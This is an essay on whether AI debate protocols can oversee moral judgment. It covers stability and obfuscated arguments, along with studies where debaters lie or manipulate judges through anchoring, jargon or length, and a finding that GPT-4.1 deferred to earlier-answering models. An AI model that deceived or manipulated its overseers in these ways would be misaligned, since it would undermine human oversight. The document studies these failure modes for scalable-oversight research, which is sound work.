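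1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The referee draws an answer at random with Bob's probability. Alice gets a small reward, 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* sub-claims, and a fixed rule determines how their answers combine.
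3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the sub-claims. The referee draws one combination and applies the rule to it.
4. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference, multiplied by a weight. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for it. The weight grows by a factor of *ρ* each round.
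6. In the last round, a person's answer takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice falsely says that ten conditions on a promise all hold. Exactly one fails, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each condition a 90% probability of holding and agrees with his earlier estimate that the whole claim is false. Alice picks a condition and says that 90% is too low. A person then checks it. Nine times in ten it holds and Alice gains 0.1; otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

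Suppose all ten conditions hold and Bob lies by giving the same probabilities. Alice again says 90% is too low, and this time she always gains 0.1. With a thousand conditions she would gain only 0.001, which is very hard to distinguish from zero. So an honest Alice needs an argument in which Bob can't deny the conclusion without being badly wrong about some sub-claim.

Alice has such an argument if she cites twelve slighting remarks and the rule is that six are enough for mistreatment. If all twelve happened, Bob can deny the mistreatment only by claiming that at least seven didn't. However he spreads his doubts, his probability for at least one remark will be too low by at least 7/12, and Alice can pick that one.

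Stability makes this precise. Let *z* be the correct answers to the sub-claims and *M* the rule that combines them. Let *z*′ be a list of answers drawn at random, in any way that makes each single answer wrong with probability at most *ε*. The decomposition is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* above zero and every such way of drawing *z*′,

P(*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ *ρε*.

A conjunction of ten true conditions is stable only when *ρ* is at least 10, while 12/7 is enough for the twelve remarks. Both values equal the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use. An earlier version of the definition relied on conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the revision appeared in July 2026.

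The protocol comes with two guarantees. *Completeness* concerns an honest Alice. If she knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her decomposition is *ρ*-stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. *Soundness* concerns an Alice who may be dishonest. For any strategy of hers there is a strategy for Bob, not much more expensive to compute, that keeps her average payoff to at most

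P(Alice's answer is correct)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more. Soundness doesn't need stability. If Alice can produce only delicate arguments, she may lose while telling the truth, but she can't profit on average from lying.

These results fall short of a working training method. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy, but the procedure it describes is one nobody could run, since it needs the correct answers at every step. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), because he has to assign probabilities to every combination of answers. For three sub-claims the factor is 512, and for twelve it is about 69 billion. The bound would be useless to someone who wanted Bob to consider all twelve remarks together, as a holist might.

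The guarantee about training also has demanding conditions. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the theorem ensures more than 95% correct answers if stability and Alice's knowledge of the sub-claims each fail on at most one question in 25,600. Training might succeed even if these conditions are not met, but the theorem would not cover a set of questions that included a few delicate moral cases.

### Whether moral verdicts have stable decompositions

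Holism doesn't determine whether a verdict is stable. In the remarks example, what each remark counts for depends on the others, yet the verdict is very stable when all twelve happened. A verdict with several independent grounds is more stable still. If the manager also hit Nadia, stole from her and threatened her, and each was enough for mistreatment, Bob would have to deny all three, which gives *ρ* = 1. An atomist who adds up fixed weights will get an unstable verdict whenever the total is close to zero.

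Parity is the bad case because, when eight facts each reverse the verdict, changing any one of them changes the answer, so *ρ* = 8. Debate handled that example in three rounds because Bob always knew which half of the list contained Alice's false claim. If he doesn't know, he has to guess at each halving, and he reaches the false claim only one time in eight. With a million facts, his chance is about one in a million. So the earlier reply to the holist depends on debaters being able to find the error, and under obfuscation they can't.

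Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important problems fall into two classes. In the first, which includes mathematical proofs, the argument depends on every step, and a computer could check it. In the second, which includes scientific claims backed by a lot of noisy evidence, the argument doesn't depend much on any single step, and prover-estimator debate could handle it. Moral arguments seem to fall into both classes. An argument that a promise binds resembles a proof, because one failed condition ruins it, while an argument from a long record of cruelty resembles a scientific case. But nobody has a program that checks proof-like moral arguments.

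The particularist's deeper objection is to the combining rule *M*, which everyone must have before the debate starts. Without a rule for getting from considerations to verdicts, we have nothing whose stability we could measure. Defenders of debate could go back to having a person judge the whole case from a summary, which needs only a very modest rule. Alice would make two sub-claims, that the summary is accurate and that, given the summary, the manager mistreated Nadia. If both are true, so is her verdict, and two true sub-claims joined in this way have *ρ* = 2.

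This avoids needing a rule that weighs moral reasons, but the same problem arises in the summary. If "accurate" means that all fifty facts in the summary are true, the argument becomes a long conjunction. Alice could claim instead that the summary is accurate *enough*, meaning that no remaining error would change the verdict. To assess that claim, a person has to know which facts matter morally, and how much.

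### Attempts to get past the stability limit

Li and colleagues propose a protocol in which Bob either rejects an oversensitive argument or picks a sub-claim to pursue. It works for the same class of problems, but Bob doesn't have to give probabilities. They prove that honesty is then each debater's best policy, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which assumes that Alice chooses a strategy and Bob then adapts to it.

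The newer guarantee also holds for every individual question, rather than only on average over many questions like the older one. This matters for ethics because a method that does well on average could still fail on the rare cases that particularists care about.

If Alice's answer is wrong, a single debate catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3 this is one in 64, so about 190 debates would catch her with 95% probability. If each split produced 99 sub-claims, the whole tree would have 970,299 final claims, and checking them all would take far more work than running the debates. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and read their answers. The number of questions it needs grows in proportion to *ρ*^*d*, even when Bob is honest and helps the judge.

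Getting around this limit would require using more than people's answers. Classical results in complexity theory use the internal structure of the computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, because someone would have to "read the code" behind it. A particularist would add that moral judgment has no such code, or at least none that anyone could write down, and so the limit is permanent for moral questions.

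*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that proves its answer to a verifier. According to Li and colleagues, the method works under either of two conditions. The first is that the computation's result survives errors in a small fraction of the human answers, which is a special case of stability. The second is that the human answers follow a low-degree polynomial, so that answers to some questions constrain the answers to others. Particularists who say that no finite formula captures moral verdicts would not expect those verdicts to meet the second condition.

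Other theoretical work from 2026 does not solve the problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge needs to read very little, but they assume all-powerful debaters, who can find every flaw. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* describes such theories as usually starting from a function that encodes our true preferences and is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI system. A particularist can accept that some function pairs each situation with the right verdict. But the theories also assume that an exchange of arguments can certify the function's outputs, which doesn't follow from its existence.

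### Rejecting an argument when someone has to act

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol errs on the side of safety when it rejects a true but unstable argument. This is plausible in their software example, because if a programmer can't give a stable argument for a change, the team can keep the old code while somebody looks into it. None of the papers on stability considers a moral choice between two acts, where rejecting the argument for one act may amount to choosing the other.

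Nadia's employer must either discipline the manager or not. Suppose six of the twelve alleged remarks are enough to count as mistreatment, and Alice's argument may have a sensitivity of at most 4.

| Remarks that happened | Correct verdict | Sensitivity of the correct argument | Can an honest Alice win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not mistreatment | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | Not mistreatment | 7 | No |
| 6 | Mistreatment | 6 | No |
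| 7 | Mistreatment | 3.5 | Yes |

If there were five or six remarks, there is no acceptable argument for the correct verdict. An employer who takes the lack of an acceptable argument to mean that the manager did nothing wrong will wrongly clear him if there were six, while one who presumes that he did something wrong will wrongly discipline him if there were five.

Defenders of debate have a good reply here. When a verdict depends on a single remark, the manager's conduct was borderline, so a mistake in either direction is fairly small. If the people in charge train with prover-estimator debate, they can also see that the debate failed, because Alice's payoff falls below a known threshold, and they can look at the case themselves.

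The reply is weaker when a verdict is unstable for some other reason. Suppose a surgeon may operate only if the patient understood the risks, agreed freely, was sober, hadn't changed her mind, and met many other conditions. If all of them hold, operating is clearly permissible, but the argument for it is a long conjunction. The argument that her consent was invalid can be stable, because it needs only one failed condition. Grouping the conditions doesn't improve Bob's chance of finding a failed one, so the number of debates needed still grows with the number of conditions. That number is practical for ten conditions but may not be for a thousand, in which case the surgeon would fail to establish that the patient's consent was valid even though it was.

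Not operating is often the right default, since most operations can wait a day while someone asks the patient again, but it is a bad default if she will die tonight without surgery. People could set different defaults for routine and urgent operations, but that would take a moral judgment the debate didn't supply, and a particularist would expect any fixed list of defaults to have exceptions too.

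## What experiments show about judges who see part of a case

The theorems about debate assume that the judge's final answer is correct. Only experiments can show whether people who have seen a few selected pieces of a case can judge the whole correctly. Nadia's employer would need to work out from fragments what the manager did and in what setting, and then decide whether it was mistreatment. Several experiments are relevant to the first task, but almost none to the second.

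### A whole picture from six pixels

In the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a classifier, on inked pixels picked at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% when given four. When the two programs chose the pixels, and the liar had to name its digit first, accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. This was a demanding test, because the liar won an image if any of the nine false digits beat the true one.

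Most of the lies that worked passed off some other digit as an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to present a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this probably happened because the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels. To prove that a 5 wasn't an 8, the honest program would have needed to reveal a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke.

The absence of something can also matter in a moral case. For example, it matters that Nadia never belittled her manager. A debater who could only show the judge messages would have trouble establishing this, but one who can speak can say so, as Alice could say that there was no threat to Maria.

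The informal cat-or-dog game did allow speech, and in the researchers' example of how it might go, the debaters supply context. Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The significance of the green spot depends on its surroundings, and the debaters describe as much of these as they need. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, but they give no figures.

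This is encouraging about context in general, but a debate about a photograph can't test the holist's claim, which is that context changes what favours an act. The surroundings of the green spot change only what the spot is evidence of.

### Questions with one right answer

For their 2019 physics debates, Barnes and colleagues set a goal of having judges pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They originally planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy beforehand and their accuracy after reading a single explanation, but dropped this to improve the rules faster.

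Their choice of questions matters more for ethics than the target does. They wanted each question to have one answer that was clearly right to anyone who understood the problem. While writing dishonest arguments, they sometimes realised that a question was underspecified and that someone could reasonably argue for a different answer. They hoped to fix such questions by changing the setup. Nadia's employer can ask for more facts but can't replace the case with a more clear-cut one.

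The team also had trouble with a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed exactly what a slinky does, but the team couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of why. They decided to avoid such questions because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater knows that something is true but not why. That was sensible for physics, but on McDowell's account a good moral judge may be in the same position, sure of a verdict but unable to explain it fully. The physics debates therefore don't show how well debate works when a judgment depends on discernment.

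### A story judged from short quotations

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, provides the best evidence that people can judge a whole from selected parts. The questions were about science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The team used only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so a single quotation was unlikely to be enough to answer them.

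The team compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 25. On average, judges saw only 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. The team estimated that judges could be right at most about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty.

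In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. This supports the main reply to the holist, because an opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence, just as Ann's side can bring up the theft of the book.

The reply also depends on the opponent noticing important evidence. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. That was only about eleven debates, but the debaters were skilled and had the whole text in front of them. An opponent's silence is therefore weaker evidence in practice than in theory. Michael's team suggest that, in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side has given positive proof, and rely more on unanswered claims as debaters improve. For a promise with many enabling conditions, the honest side would then have to establish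 each condition, which is the burden that debate was meant to remove.

Judges also missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the wrong debate verdicts, and in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition. A quarter of the errors came after judges stopped at the first round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. One debate could have several of these faults. In earlier experiments on the same set of questions, debates with one or two turns hadn't improved accuracy significantly. Michael's team suspect that debaters argue more carefully when the judge can always ask for another round.

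Obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in these debates, but the team point out that, unlike the physics debates, theirs had quotations as evidence, a judge who could ask questions, and no recursive structure. They also didn't look for questions on which obfuscation would be easy.

A reader of a story has to interpret one passage in the light of others, so this experiment comes closer to moral judgment than the ones on pixels or physics do. But all the earlier readers with unlimited time agreed on the answer to each question. The judges also had no stake in the answers. In 91% of the debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues say they didn't test ethical questions or judges with strong opinions.

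### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

People rarely come to a moral question undecided. Two studies have tested how debate affects judges who start with a belief about the subject, but both used factual questions.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Two copies of the model GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, using reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

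*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each participant saw only one debate. Five experiments involved 507 people in all.

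| Study | What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

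Debate helped judges modestly in both studies, and a single adviser didn't help. In the later study, judges answered 57.6% of two-choice questions correctly after a debate, where guessing would give 50%.

Rahman and colleagues also found that, among judges with mainstream beliefs, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points for this group, but by only 4.7 points for sceptics, a difference too small to rule out chance. When judges of either kind were wrong and very confident, debate corrected them only a third of the time. Debate seems better at protecting a right answer than at correcting a confident wrong one, so it may do little for a judge who is sure of a mistaken moral view.

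Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges could use what they learned from a debate to answer a related question, which bears directly on debates that follow one path. For example, a judge might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research, and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned from the debate that such aircraft existed should have been able to work this out. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit transfers, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0 for the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% on the related questions, which is no evidence of transfer. The judges may have learned about the disputed point but little about related ones.

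This counts against the hopeful view that a judge who follows one line of argument will understand the whole case better. It doesn't undermine the theory of debate, which never required the judge to understand the unexplored branches.

The improvement with several judges is consistent with Irving and colleagues' suggestion that majority votes might help remedy biased judging. Voting helps when judges make different errors. If everyone who reads a list of trivial remarks makes the same mistake about what the remarks show together, a vote won't correct it and will make it look better supported.

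Model judges had less consistent results. After debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Since a trained model would judge most debates in a full-scale system, good results with people wouldn't be enough to show that the system worked.

Carro and colleagues also summarise research that bears on the final judgment in ethics. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once the debaters in Nadia's case have laid out the twelve remarks and their setting, they no longer know any facts that the judge lacks. If these results on factual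 questions also hold in ethics, debate will help with the final judgment only if the debaters are better moral judges than the person deciding, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

### Persuasive style in detective stories

Skilled advocates choose what to emphasise and how to present it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the presentation matters. They produced 68 debates from four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Four debates were plain. In the other 64, one side used a technique that exploits a known weakness in human judgment: anchoring (fixing the judge's attention on an early claim), faulty reasoning, professional-sounding jargon or length. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

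The manipulated side gained 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In the researchers' model, moving the manipulation from one side to the other would change the verdict of about 17 readers in a hundred. Manipulation helped the false side as well as the true one. The estimates for the separate techniques ran from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself. The study therefore supports the claim that persuasive style as a whole influences judges, but it doesn't establish which techniques are responsible.

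The way Liu and colleagues selected the manipulated debates affects how much we should make of the 8.6 points. They first showed each debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one. The figure is therefore an estimate for manipulation that had already worked on some judge, and clumsier attempts might do less. But training would select for arguments that work, so a trained debater's arguments might resemble those in the screened debates more than those in unscreened ones.

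The second feature is more favourable to debate. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's arguments and rebuttals and left the opponent's words as they were, so nobody in the debate pointed out the fallacies or the padding. The opponents had no chance to respond to the manipulation, although Liu and colleagues conclude that style can sway people even when an opponent can respond. Only 30% of participants identified the manipulated side unaided. Those who did chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. An opponent who pointed out the manipulation might therefore have weakened its effect, although the people who noticed it may just have been better judges.

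The rules also prevented debaters from introducing new evidence in their rebuttals. In Maria's case, if the threat came up late, that rule could stop Alice from revealing in reply that Maria had renewed her promise. A real debate would need to allow that reply.

The particularist worries more about how facts are selected than about jargon. Each debater in the detective study opened with preselected facts that favoured its own suspect, much as Bob does when he lists trivial remarks. Every version of a story had the same openings, so the study can't show how much they influenced participants. Participants were right more often when the true accuser spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). This might be because the first account shapes how people interpret the case, but it could also be because some mysteries were easier than others. There were only four stories, and the true accuser always spoke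 first in two of them and second in the other two.

Among participants who explained their decision, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. This points to a limit in the analogy with ethics. In a detective story, a judge can discount the rhetoric and look for physical evidence such as muddy boots. Nadia's judge can do the same when checking whether the manager made a remark, but no physical evidence will show that the twelve remarks amounted to mistreatment.

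Michael's team raised a related concern about questions that depend on the judge's own values. A debater might persuade the judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests or broader moral norms. The team could not test this with their stories, because the judges had to find the answer that the question's author had marked as correct.

Stronger debaters may make the judge's task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games that stand in for human oversight of AI. At a fixed gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

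### Language models on moral dilemmas

In two studies from 2025, language models argued about moral questions. Neither study had a human judge, and they couldn't measure accuracy because there was no agreed list of right answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 questions, 250 from sets of moral and causal scenarios and 50 on contentious matters of opinion. Four models debated them in pairs, and a weaker model picked the winner. Before the debates, the researchers asked each debater for its own view several times in different words. They dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's view, which left 145. This made the models' beliefs easier to identify, but it removed the questions on which wording mattered most, which researchers would want to keep in a study of framing.

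The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Carro and colleagues take this to support the central hope of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It supports part of that hope, since insincerity seems to make debaters less persuasive. But a debater who sincerely holds a mistaken moral view would have the same advantage. If Bob believes that a slight matters only when it is serious by itself, his sincerity will help him defend the manager.

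Other results in the same study suggest that the judge was unreliable. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Another model, asked to compare pairs of arguments, rated those that went against the debater's own beliefs higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. The arguments that won were often not the ones that seemed best.

The models' initial views also followed a pattern that a holist would find suspicious. When a scenario set "Do not break the law" against "Do not break a promise", the models consistently put the law first. The researchers sorted the scenarios into 34 categories of conflict like this one and found statistically stable preferences in all of them. If two debaters share a fixed ranking of principles, one of them must still think to argue that in this case the law is trivial and the promise is serious. A debater might learn to do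 that to win, but only if judges reward arguments for such exceptions.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave verdicts, read one another's reasons, and could then change their verdicts.

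When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models answered one after another, GPT-4.1 became highly inclined to agree with whichever model had already answered, even though the facts of each dispute were the same in both formats. Holists expect a verdict to change when a morally relevant part of the context changes. But the order of answers isn't morally relevant to whether someone treated a friend badly, so it shouldn't affect a good judge's verdict.

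These disputes are closer to Nadia's case than anything else in the experiments described above. But every model read the entire post rather than fragments of it, and the models had no separate judge to persuade. The posts are also one-sided, since each comes from a party to the conflict. The forum allows for this with a verdict that more information is needed, which resembles the plea of ignorance that Irving and colleagues wanted to allow debaters. In the kind of debate they proposed, a second debater would have a reason to supply what the poster left out.

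### Testing whether longer debates reduce moral bias

Irving and colleagues suggested an experiment that would address the question more closely. Researchers would pick a subject on which people who answer alone are prone to bias, and measure how bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three.

None of the studies above did this with moral questions. Rahman and colleagues came closest on bias, because their judges had strong prior beliefs, but every debate had three rounds and the claims were factual. The two studies of moral dilemmas had no human judges, so they could not measure changes in human bias.

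Researchers could measure bias without knowing the right verdict by looking for influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the order in which judges hear the facts. In a debate about Nadia, for example, half the judges could first hear that the manager joked about her lunch, while the other half first hear that she had asked him to stop. Suppose that after one statement, 30% of the first group and 70% of the second call it mistreatment, and that after three statements the figures are 52% and 56%. The opening statement's influence would have dropped from 40 points to 4.

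The two groups could still agree on the wrong verdict, since a persuasive debater might win over both. It would therefore help to add a third group, who read the full record at their own pace without any debaters. These readers could also be wrong, but particularists could hardly object that they had seen too little context. If judges who saw three statements usually agreed with these readers, that would be good evidence that one path can substitute for the whole case.

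To test decomposition, each member of a fourth group could rate a single remark, and a fixed rule could combine the ratings. Holists would predict that this group clears the manager more often than the full readers do. Defenders of debate would predict that the debate judges clear the manager no more often than the full readers do. Running each case twice with one modifier changed, such as whether the manager knew that Nadia's father had just died, could also show which groups notice that the change makes the same remarks count for more.

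None of the experiments above compares debate with decomposition on a moral question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes a related comparison between debate and a method in which AI advisers cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. It argues that the cooperative method needs a less capable judge than adversarial persuasion, which needs a highly capable one. This would hold in ethics only if a moral disagreement can be reduced to a point that is easier to judge than the original question, and particularists who reject combination rules doubt that it can.

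## Whether judgments of single cases can train a model for new ones

A judge who hears about Maria's promise only has to get that case right. Particularists should like this, because they think good moral judgment responds to the case at hand. But the purpose of the debates is to train a system that will later answer questions nobody has debated, so the system has to learn something from Maria's case that applies to the next one.

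### Two places where verdicts have to carry over

Irving and colleagues rely twice on judgments of single cases to train a model for new ones. First, people don't have time to judge every debate, so a model learns to predict their verdicts and then decides most debates in their place. If judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, this model can be less capable than the debaters and should need less training data. Researchers can check the model by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. Second, the system must apply what it learned from these verdicts after training, when it gives its answer and no debate follows.

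A high rate of agreement between the learned judge and people could hide the errors that holists worry about. Suppose that in one of every hundred debates about promises, someone extracted the promise with a threat. A learned judge that always favors keeping the promise will agree with people 99% of the time but be wrong in every case involving a threat. Researchers could test such cases separately, but they would first have to think of threats, fraud and anything else that can stop a promise from counting.

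The learned judge gets help from the debaters. Bob tells it that Luis threatened Maria and explains why that matters, so it only has to recognise a good objection. The debaters also have an incentive to find its blind spots. If it ignored threats, Alice would learn to defend coerced promises, and people who kept checking a sample of current debates would see more and more bad verdicts.

Once training ends there is no Bob, and the system has to notice the threat by itself. It has had some practice at this, because a debater wins by opening with an answer that survives the best reply. Irving and colleagues add that a system could simulate a debate before answering, and think it plausible that strong models would look for objections to their own ideas even without such training. They also worry that two debaters who have both become honest might forget how to point out flaws, and that one of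 them could then go back to lying and win for a while. Modifiers could drop out of the training data in a similar way. If both debaters know about the threat, both will say from the start that Maria needn't go, and the learned judge will be trained on few debates in which anyone has to explain why.

Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't designed to make systems robust to situations unlike those in training, and that other methods will have to do this. The difficulty is therefore not unique to debate, but it remains for anyone who hopes that debate escapes the particularist's objection by treating cases one at a time.

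### Why learning from cases seems to need a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone whose verdict on an act changes as she learns more facts. She thinks the act is wrong when she learns that it broke a promise, right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when she learns that many more people died as a result. If two speakers had supplied these facts in turn, this would have been a debate.

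Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that reasons vary with context, but they hold that right acts have something in common that we could describe. We learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts, so the examples and the new acts must share some pattern, however complicated.

Suppose eight facts can each hold or not, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible situations, and a learner knows the correct verdict in 200 of them. If any assignment of verdicts to situations is possible, 2⁵⁶ assignments fit everything the learner knows. For each of the other 56 situations, the act is right under exactly half of these assignments, so the 200 known verdicts give the learner no information about the remaining ones.

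Suppose the verdict depends on parity, as in the earlier example, but only some of the eight facts matter and the learner doesn't know which. The learner does know that the act is permissible when none of the facts holds. Eight lessons are then enough, one for each fact on its own, because a fact matters if the act is wrong when that fact alone holds. So a learner can cope with even extreme holism if the verdicts follow a familiar kind of pattern, but without any pattern even mild holism is too much.

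McKeever and Ridge argue that moral reasons must follow patterns because some people are good moral judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides their argument into two steps. First, knowing the verdict in a particular case requires only default principles, which say that a feature gives a reason if other things are equal. Second, a person of practical wisdom can reliably judge a full range of new cases, which they argue is possible only if there are finitely many kinds of reason and finitely many conditions that enable or defeat them in regular ways. They conclude that the wise person grasps exceptionless principles, at least implicitly.

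Critics have disputed both steps of the argument. Mark Schroeder replies that in other areas we regularly gain knowledge without principles, and that its defenders expect too much of wise people. Others object that a person can know something without being able to rule out everything that might have defeated it. Uri Leibowitz treats moral wisdom as a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in completely new ones.

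Leibowitz's reply is a reasonable defence of particularism, but it offers little reassurance to someone training a model. If even wise people fail when circumstances are new enough, a model that learned from their verdicts will probably fail there too, and it may meet such circumstances more often than they do. Particularists also have their own reason to want an account of learning. Nate Jackson (2016), who looks for one in the philosopher John Dewey's work, says that an inability to make sense of moral education would be a serious objection to particularism.

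### Default reasons

Particularists can say that learners acquire defaults. For Dancy, pain is bad by default, meaning that its badness needs no further explanation, but something must explain any case in which pain isn't bad. In earlier work he treated "pain is bad" more modestly, as a reminder that pain has often been bad before. Defaults let a particularist say that experience of past cases helps with new ones, although no list of exceptions is complete.

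In a debate, Bob would explain why a particular promise doesn't count. After training, the system has learned the default that promises count, and it must work out for itself why one doesn't. Defaults are the easiest thing to learn from verdicts because they are usually right. The learned judge, for example, was right about 99 promises in a hundred.

The philosopher Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to generics, sentences such as "tigers have stripes" that tolerate exceptions. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" allows far more exceptions than "mosquitoes have wings", and on Thakral's account "stealing is wrong" can likewise have more exceptions than "pleasure is good". A model would therefore have to learn both the principle and how readily it admits exceptions. It could learn the latter from verdicts if the training debates included enough exceptions of each kind. New kinds of exception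 are harder to handle. A person who understands why a promise made under threat isn't binding can work out that one obtained by fraud probably isn't either, but a model that has only learned to associate the word "threat" with a verdict can't.

### Concepts with no descriptive shape

Particularists influenced by McDowell say that evaluative concepts are shapeless, meaning that cruel acts, for example, have nothing in common that we could state in purely descriptive terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that a word applies to things because of what they are like, so those things can't be a random collection. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this argument.

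The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak version of the claim from a strong one. The weak version is that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't contain a descriptive pattern, though someone who already knew which acts were cruel might discover one. The strong version is that there is no such pattern to discover. Only the strong version is a problem for training, and the encyclopedia notes that reflecting on moral concepts and words isn't enough to settle whether it is true.

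If a model trained on neutral descriptions of acts correctly picked out cruel acts of quite new kinds, that would be some evidence against the strong version. The descriptions would have to be neutral because someone who writes that a manager made "slighting remarks" has already partly judged the act, and a model that answers correctly may just be repeating that judgment.

Some philosophers think that the moral significance of some terms varies less than Dancy allows. Rebecca Stangl argues that a vice always counts against an act, while a virtue such as mercy can count against an act by making it unjust. Constantine Sandis holds that the virtues have the same moral value everywhere, although reasons and duties vary, and he thinks this makes moral education easier to explain. If either is right, a model could learn once that cruelty counts against an act and rely on that afterwards. It would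 still have to recognise cruelty in unfamiliar settings, which shapelessness would make difficult.

### Whether a neural network favours either side

Neural networks learn from examples rather than from rules written into them, and they can classify new cases. This seems at first to support particularism, and Dancy suggested that such networks could help us understand how people classify situations without relying on principles. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, used simple networks that classified moral cases to raise doubts about this suggestion.

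Guarini's discussion focuses on whether a standard is *surveyable*, meaning short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. He thinks a principle one encyclopaedia volume long would probably be too long for us. Computers can use much longer ones. He calculates that the more than 200 million lines of code in one operating system would fill about 1,000 volumes. So a network's verdicts may follow a principle even though nobody can state it.

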